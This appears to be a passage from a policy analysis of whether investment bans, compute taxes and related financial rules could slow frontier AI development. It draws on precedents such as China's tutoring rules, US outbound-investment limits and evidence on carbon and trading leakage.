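Textron announced in August 2016 that it would end production of its cluster weapon. It blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. The US armed forces had not bought the weapon for years, so Textron depended on foreign customers such as Saudi Arabia, which had ordered $641 million worth in 2013. In May 2016, after reports that the Saudi-led coalition had used cluster bombs in civilian areas of Yemen, the White House blocked further transfers to Saudi Arabia. Textron did not complain of a shortage of capital, and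 the weapon was a small part of a company with more than $13 billion in yearly revenue.

Investors may have mattered more in South Korea. The conglomerate Hanwha, which also sells solar panels, wanted European investors who would not buy shares in a cluster-munitions producer. In 2020 it moved its cluster-munitions business into a new company and sold its stake. The boycott changed the owner, but the new company continued production much as before.

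### US investment in Chinese AI

The closest precedent for an AI investment ban is the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule prohibits Americans from making some investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires them to notify the Treasury of others.

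Whether an AI investment is banned or only has to be reported depends partly on training compute. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and must report an investment if the model was trained with more than 10^23, according to LexBlog. The ban starts at 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It also covers models of any size intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use is exempt.

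A strong model can fall below the main threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's model was at a third of the threshold, so an American could have invested and then told the Treasury, unless DeepSeek intended the model for one of the prohibited uses.

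JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* explains that the rule also applies to foreign companies that Americans control, and that Americans may not direct a prohibited deal for someone else. But the rule exempts publicly traded shares, index funds and small passive stakes in investment funds, so an American who can't finance a Chinese start-up may buy its shares once it is listed, unless another law forbids it.

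The Treasury enforces the rule without approving deals in advance. Investors have to investigate the Chinese company themselves, and Nixon Peabody's *US outbound investment security program* (2024) notes that they cannot even get an advisory opinion. Penalties match those for breaking US sanctions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations*. The civil fine can be twice the value of the deal, and a deliberate violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also order an investor to sell the investment.

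The rule at first relied on an emergency order from President Biden. Congress gave it a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act will extend the programme to more technologies and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (while Maduro's government is in power), according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). These changes won't take effect until the Treasury issues new regulations, which are due by March 2027, as HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) explains. The act will lapse after seven years unless Congress renews it.

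US investors were once important to Chinese AI. Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University found that US investors took part in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period, though some of it came from other investors in the same deals.

Most of the decline came before the ban. The value of deals involving US venture capital in Chinese start-ups of all kinds fell 71%, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data reported by Reuters. The rule took effect more than two years later. China had punished several of its own technology companies and destroyed the value of its tutoring industry, and venture investors could no longer count on selling their stakes through a US listing. Interest rates had also risen. Some investors may have left because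 they expected a US ban, but nobody has separated this effect from the other causes.

There is little sign that the loss of American money slowed the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek's money came from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his problem was the US embargo on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model on several tests, the same month the investment rule took effect. Other developers raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and local governments. In January 2025, state-backed investors created an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion.

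Start-ups without a rich parent company may have suffered more, but even they could sometimes raise money from American investors. In 2025 the US venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders that built its AI agent on other developers' models. The Treasury reportedly asked about the deal, which shows that even a well-advised investor could not be sure what the rule covered.

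### What the effective bans had in common

Activity clearly fell in only some of these cases, and the cases with the largest investor losses were not those with the largest declines in activity. Tutoring and online gambling companies lost billions of dollars in market value within days, but US online gambling continued until prosecutors acted.

| Case | Did the government control the activity? | Could other money replace what the ban removed? | Was demand strong? | Did the activity fall? |
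|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring in China | Yes, at centres; hardly at home | Not for large chains | Yes | Sharply at centres, less overall |
| US online poker, 2006–2011 | No | Yes, players' fees | Yes | Little |
| US online poker after the prosecutions | Partly | Yes, players' fees | Yes | Yes, at the largest sites |
| Textron's cluster weapon | Yes, through export approvals | Textron did not need it | No | Production ended |
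| Chinese AI | Not the US government | Yes, Chinese investors | Yes | No sign of it |

The most consistent difference is direct control of the activity. Frontier AI would be easier to control directly than tutoring, because a teacher needs only a table and a pupil, while a leading training run needs a very large data centre, a great deal of electricity and chips from a few suppliers. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, which Koonin thinks they could not do from outside. They would have a better chance with access to the developer's records and staff.

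Frontier AI does not meet the condition about money, because the few very large US developers have many possible financiers, including their own customers and suppliers. Google can also spend its search profits on AI without any investor's permission. China's tutoring rules addressed this problem by barring listed companies from buying tutoring businesses, even with cash. A US equivalent would have to stop Google's parent company, Alphabet, from funding its own AI research.

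Anthropic could also continue for years. Suppose the US banned all new investment in the company today and its revenue stayed at $68 billion a year. It has about $249 billion in cash, including the proceeds of the underwriters' extra shares. Its purchase commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027, and salaries and other costs might take another $30 billion. The shortfall would then be about $79 billion a year, and the cash would last until about mid-2030, or longer if revenue grew. OpenAI would probably have to cut its plans much sooner.

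Demand for AI is very different from demand for Textron's weapon, which had only a few government customers. Textron could also give up the weapon without much damage to the company, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have no other business. AI developers would therefore have a strong reason to look for exemptions, as the tutoring chains looked for subjects that the rules did not cover. A ban would work better if it left them a profitable alternative, such as selling access to existing models.

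### The legal powers a government would need

China's leaders could abolish an industry's profits with a single policy document, but the US president has no comparable power over American investment in an American developer. The emergency law behind the original outbound rule covers only threats that come largely from abroad and property in which a foreigner has an interest. The COINS Act likewise covers companies linked to the listed countries.

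Some existing powers could block part of the investment in AI companies. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act allows the president to stop a foreign investor from taking control of a US company if the deal threatens national security. This might prevent a foreign state fund from gaining influence over a developer, though many small passive stakes fall outside the law. Antitrust agencies can ask a court to stop Google or Amazon from buying more of Anthropic, but they would have to show that the purchase would harm competition. Neither power would stop an American pension fund from buying shares.

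A general ban would need a new act of Congress. US law already bars particular investors from particular assets. For example, the Volcker rule, which Congress passed in 2010 and which took effect in stages from 2012, bars banks from owning most hedge funds and private equity funds. A law that stopped future purchases would probably survive a court challenge more easily than one that forced investors to give up shares they own, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property.

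The law would have to define the banned activity, and could start from the outbound rule's compute thresholds. It would have to cover loans, leases and customers' advance payments as well as shares, or developers could raise the money in those ways instead. Regulators would need the power to inspect training records, since an investor often can't tell how large a future model will be. They would also need penalties for both developers and investors.

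Even then, companies could pay for training out of profits unless Congress also limited what they may train with their own money. That limit would regulate AI training directly. Once a government had the powers to enforce it, the investment ban would mainly help by making the limit harder to evade.

The EU treaties protect the free movement of capital between countries, which would be another obstacle for a member state that wanted to ban investment in AI companies. Governments can restrict capital movement for reasons of public policy or public security, but a court could ask whether a narrower measure would have worked. The bans on financing cluster munitions are easier to defend on that test because the countries that passed them had already outlawed the weapons.

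## Whether the investment would move to other countries

A government can regulate its own investors, banks and companies, but it can regulate foreigners only when they do business in the country or depend on its products. Some of the activity that a rule prevents at home may therefore move abroad, which economists call leakage. If a US rule stopped $100 billion of data-centre construction in the country and companies built $30 billion of it elsewhere, leakage would be 30%.

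Opponents of restrictions expect leakage in AI to be large and dangerous. Koonin argues that dozens of countries are pursuing frontier AI, that the main methods are in the open literature, and that anyone can buy computing power. On this view, a limit would restrain democracies, where outsiders can see whether companies obey, and give a military advantage to governments whose compliance nobody could check. Ostertag expects a US compute tax to move investment abroad while barely slowing worldwide progress. In that case, the US would lose influence over how developers train their models, and the risk could rise if whoever took the lead were less careful.

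### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers often distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and they use algorithms that American researchers discovered. US companies also can't yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so China might obtain a much stronger model soon after an American company trained it. Slower US progress would leave less to copy or steal and give US companies time to improve their security.

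Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In August the forecasters put the US lead at about 4–8 months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. At that rate, Chinese developers working alone would make 4–8 months of progress in a year, which is between a third and two-thirds of the present pace.

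The table shows how long Chinese developers would take to close a six-month lead, depending on how fast they could progress without new American models to copy.

| US pace after the rule | China alone at half the present pace | China alone at the full present pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 12 months | 6 months |
| A quarter of the present pace | 24 months | 8 months |
| Half the present pace | Never | 12 months |
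| Nine-tenths of the present pace | Never | 60 months |

The objection assumes a case close to the one in the last column. The same assumption matters for a 50% compute tax, which by the earlier estimate would cause a one-time delay of about three to four months for American developers. That delay would cut a six-month lead by more than half if Chinese developers kept their pace, but by much less if they had to wait for American models.

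The forecasters do not show how they arrived at the figure of one year. Chinese developers might learn to do more of their own research once they had less to copy. A shortage of chips could slow them whether or not they did.

The forecasters also argue that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. This argument applies better to the training limits they propose than to a financial rule, because a government can lift a training limit in a day, but a data centre that nobody financed would still take years to build.

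### What can leave, and how quickly

Investors can move their money in a day without the company moving. If US pension funds had to sell their Anthropic shares, a fund in Norway or Abu Dhabi could buy them, and Anthropic would stay in San Francisco. These purchases would make the rule less effective, but they wouldn't give another country an AI industry.

Moving a company's legal seat takes months, and US tax law removes much of the benefit. If a US company's former shareholders own at least 80% of its new foreign parent, the US still taxes the parent as an American company. A developer could avoid this by merging with a large foreign company, but the government can make that harder. In April 2016 Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with the Ireland-based Allergan two days after the Treasury tightened its rules.

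A start-up can leave more easily. Manus, a company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore within months of Benchmark's investment.

Existing data centres can hardly move. New ones usually take two years or more to build, mainly because they need a large supply of electricity. Exporting advanced chips to many countries also requires a US licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At $30,000 a chip, that is about $1 billion per company, which is tiny compared with the $720–740 billion that hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The US can therefore limit how much computing power moves abroad, if it is willing to refuse licences for its own companies' foreign sites.

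Even so, the industry is growing so fast that companies have not yet built most of the capacity they will use in 2030. A tax on US data centres could affect where they build the rest, even if no existing data centre closed.

Researchers can leave within months, although they need visas, can't legally take trade secrets with them and may have to give up stock awards. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the US. Many of them could probably find work in China, but they would need chips there too.

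A developer that moves everything abroad still wants American and European customers, so governments can regulate its sales there. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers models on the European market wherever the developer trained them.

### Research credits and venture capital

Research spending moves readily between US states. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) used state data from 1981 to 2004 to study tax credits for company research. When a state raised its credit by one percentage point, research there eventually rose by 3–4%, but research in other states fell by about as much, so the national total hardly changed.

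A tax on AI research in California alone could therefore send much of the work to Texas. Moving it to another country is harder, because a company that moves between states keeps the same currency, federal law and access to chips, and its staff don't need visas. Wilson left open how easily research moves between countries, but the study by Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen suggests that it moves less easily than between states. In the nine countries they studied, a 10% rise in the cost of research reduced the amount of research by just under 10% in the long run, compared with a little over 20% in the states Wilson studied.

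The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), seems to have discouraged some foreign investors. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology start-ups with those in the US and the rest of the world. After the law took effect in May 2018, European start-ups completed fewer financing deals and raised less money, and new companies that relied on data were affected most. Data Catalyst, an institute that supported the research, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal (PR Newswire). An earlier draft found a smaller fall in the number of deals, 18%, according to ITIF (2018).

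Later work found that American investors cut back more sharply than European ones. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used data from 2014 to 2019 and found that EU deals led by US investors fell by 20.6% relative to deals in the US. Deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. US investors also became about 37% more likely to invest alongside Europeans, usually with a European investor leading the deal. A revised version (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that established US investors led deals and invested alone less often.

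These comparisons may exaggerate Europe's loss. If $10 million moves from a European start-up to an American one, the gap between them grows by $20 million, although Europe has lost only $10 million. The GDPR covers even foreign companies if they serve people in the EU, so a start-up gained little by moving. Investors probably stayed away because they did not know what compliance would cost, and that uncertainty is a greater worry for a new company than for Google or Anthropic. A vague AI rule could discourage investment in small developers, while the largest ones could pay lawyers to deal with it.

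### Share trading in Sweden

In January 1984 Sweden began taxing share trades at 0.5% for each purchase and each sale, and it doubled the rates in July 1986. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market* (Umlauf, 1993) found that a large part of the trading moved to London after the increase. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a Canadian parliamentary paper, reports that 60% of trading in the 11 most active share classes moved, which was about 30% of all Swedish share trading.

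Foreign traders could avoid Sweden's tax by using a broker in London, because it applied to the services of Swedish brokers. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) reports that large US institutions paid an average of 1.36% in tax to buy and sell Swedish shares in 1987 but only 0.26% in 1990, although the official rate stayed at 2%. Britain instead taxes the registration of a British company's shares, so trading abroad does not avoid the tax. *Taxing Derivatives Transactions* (2014), a campaign paper from Stamp Out Poverty, cites an estimate that up to 60% of those who pay the British tax live outside the UK.

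Sweden abolished the tax in December 1991, but only some of the trading returned at first. Stockholm's average share of trading in the large companies that Campbell and Froot followed rose from 52% in 1991 to 56% in 1992. Some of the trading might have moved to London even without the tax, or traders may have had little reason to leave once they were established there.

Dollar lending also moved to London when the US government tried to limit capital exports. The Canadian paper reports that the market for dollar deposits and loans outside the US grew from $20 billion in 1964 to more than $3 trillion in 1988, though inflation and oil money contributed too.

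Trading in Ericsson's shares went abroad, but Ericsson remained a Swedish company. Sweden's experience is therefore much better evidence about how easily AI financing could move than about whether research would. A tax on AI loans arranged in New York would probably drive the loans to London. A tax on all the computing power a US company uses, wherever the chips are, would be harder to avoid, as the British tax is.

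### Carbon leakage

Steelworks and cement plants resemble data centres more closely than share trades do, because they are expensive, use a lot of energy and stay in one place for years. When a country makes carbon emissions more expensive, its factories may lose business to foreign competitors, whose emissions then rise. This is called carbon leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found an average predicted leakage of 27% across 25 modelling studies, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. Leakage can be negative if foreign companies adopt the cleaner methods that a carbon price encourages.

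Estimates from actual emissions and trade are mostly lower:

| Source | What it covers | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* | Manufacturing in 49 countries, 2000–2020 | Median about 3%, average 14% |
| *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* | Cement and steel | About 13% |
| Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* | 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them under the EU's carbon market | No evidence of any |

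The first two studies are OECD working papers. Carbon prices differed only modestly between countries during the third study, so its results don't rule out companies leaving to avoid a much higher price. Chen and colleagues also report that some studies found companies moving investment out of the EU and out of Chinese regions with carbon markets. Small countries can lose more; *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) predicts leakage of about 70% for a Danish carbon tax.

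Suppose a US rule reduced American companies' use of computing power by 20%. At 14% leakage, the worldwide reduction would equal about 17% of US use, and at 70% it would equal 6%. Leakage in AI could be higher than in steel because developers can serve customers over the internet with almost no transport costs. It could also increase because foreign buyers could get more chips at lower prices if American companies bought fewer, just as lower demand for coal in one country makes it cheaper elsewhere. As long as factories can sell every chip they make, foreign buyers could replace nearly all the lost American purchases unless export controls prevented it.

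The danger from AI depends partly on which developer leads and how careful it is, not only on the total amount of computing power, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Even low leakage could be harmful if it put a reckless developer ahead. On the other hand, if the AI Futures Project is right about copying, slower US research would also slow progress abroad, which would be negative leakage.

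### Acting with other countries

Leakage falls when more countries take part. Chen and colleagues found that covering another 10% of world emissions lowers predicted leakage by nearly five percentage points. In one model they reviewed, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

The global minimum corporate tax shows how countries can discourage companies from leaving even when some governments refuse to join. More than 130 countries agreed on it in October 2021. Large multinationals must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country. If a company pays only 9% in one of them, its home government can collect the other 6%. If the home government doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect it.

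A compute tax could work similarly. If an American developer trained a model in the United Arab Emirates to avoid a 50% tax, the US would charge the developer 50% anyway. If the US refused, European governments could collect the tax from the developer's European business.

But the minimum tax has lost much of its reach. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the US, and Republicans in Congress then threatened extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt multinationals with US parents from the rules for collecting the difference, although these companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. A compute tax with the same exemption would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

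Bank regulators face the same problem. The UK postponed the latest Basel rules until January 2027, partly to see what the US would do.

An AI agreement might need fewer members than a tax or climate agreement, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print their finest patterns. The AI Futures Project estimates that US limits alone could gain at most about a year, while an agreement with China could gain years or even decades. It also warns that if the agreement collapsed, developers could use idle chips to progress very quickly. Financial rules that reduced chip purchases would leave fewer idle chips than a limit on training would.

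### Whether the rules could reach Chinese and Gulf money

Most of the money behind Chinese AI comes from inside China. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. It earns most of its revenue from Chinese shoppers and businesses, so an American or European rule for investors could hardly affect that spending, or the spending of government-backed funds. Some developers also sell shares in Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million in January 2026. The US could bar Americans from more of these purchases than its outbound-investment rule already does, but Chinese and Gulf investors could buy the shares instead.

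Gulf states invest income from oil and gas, much of it in American companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. The US can restrict these purchases because the companies selling the shares are American. It cannot directly restrict Gulf investment in Chinese developers, such as Zhipu, which Saudi Aramco's venture fund financed in 2024.

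The US can indirectly control foreign companies' investments when those companies need American technology. G42 needed American chips, and US officials pressed it to cut its ties with China. It sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Europe could not easily have applied the same pressure because it has no chip designer comparable to Nvidia, although the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines.
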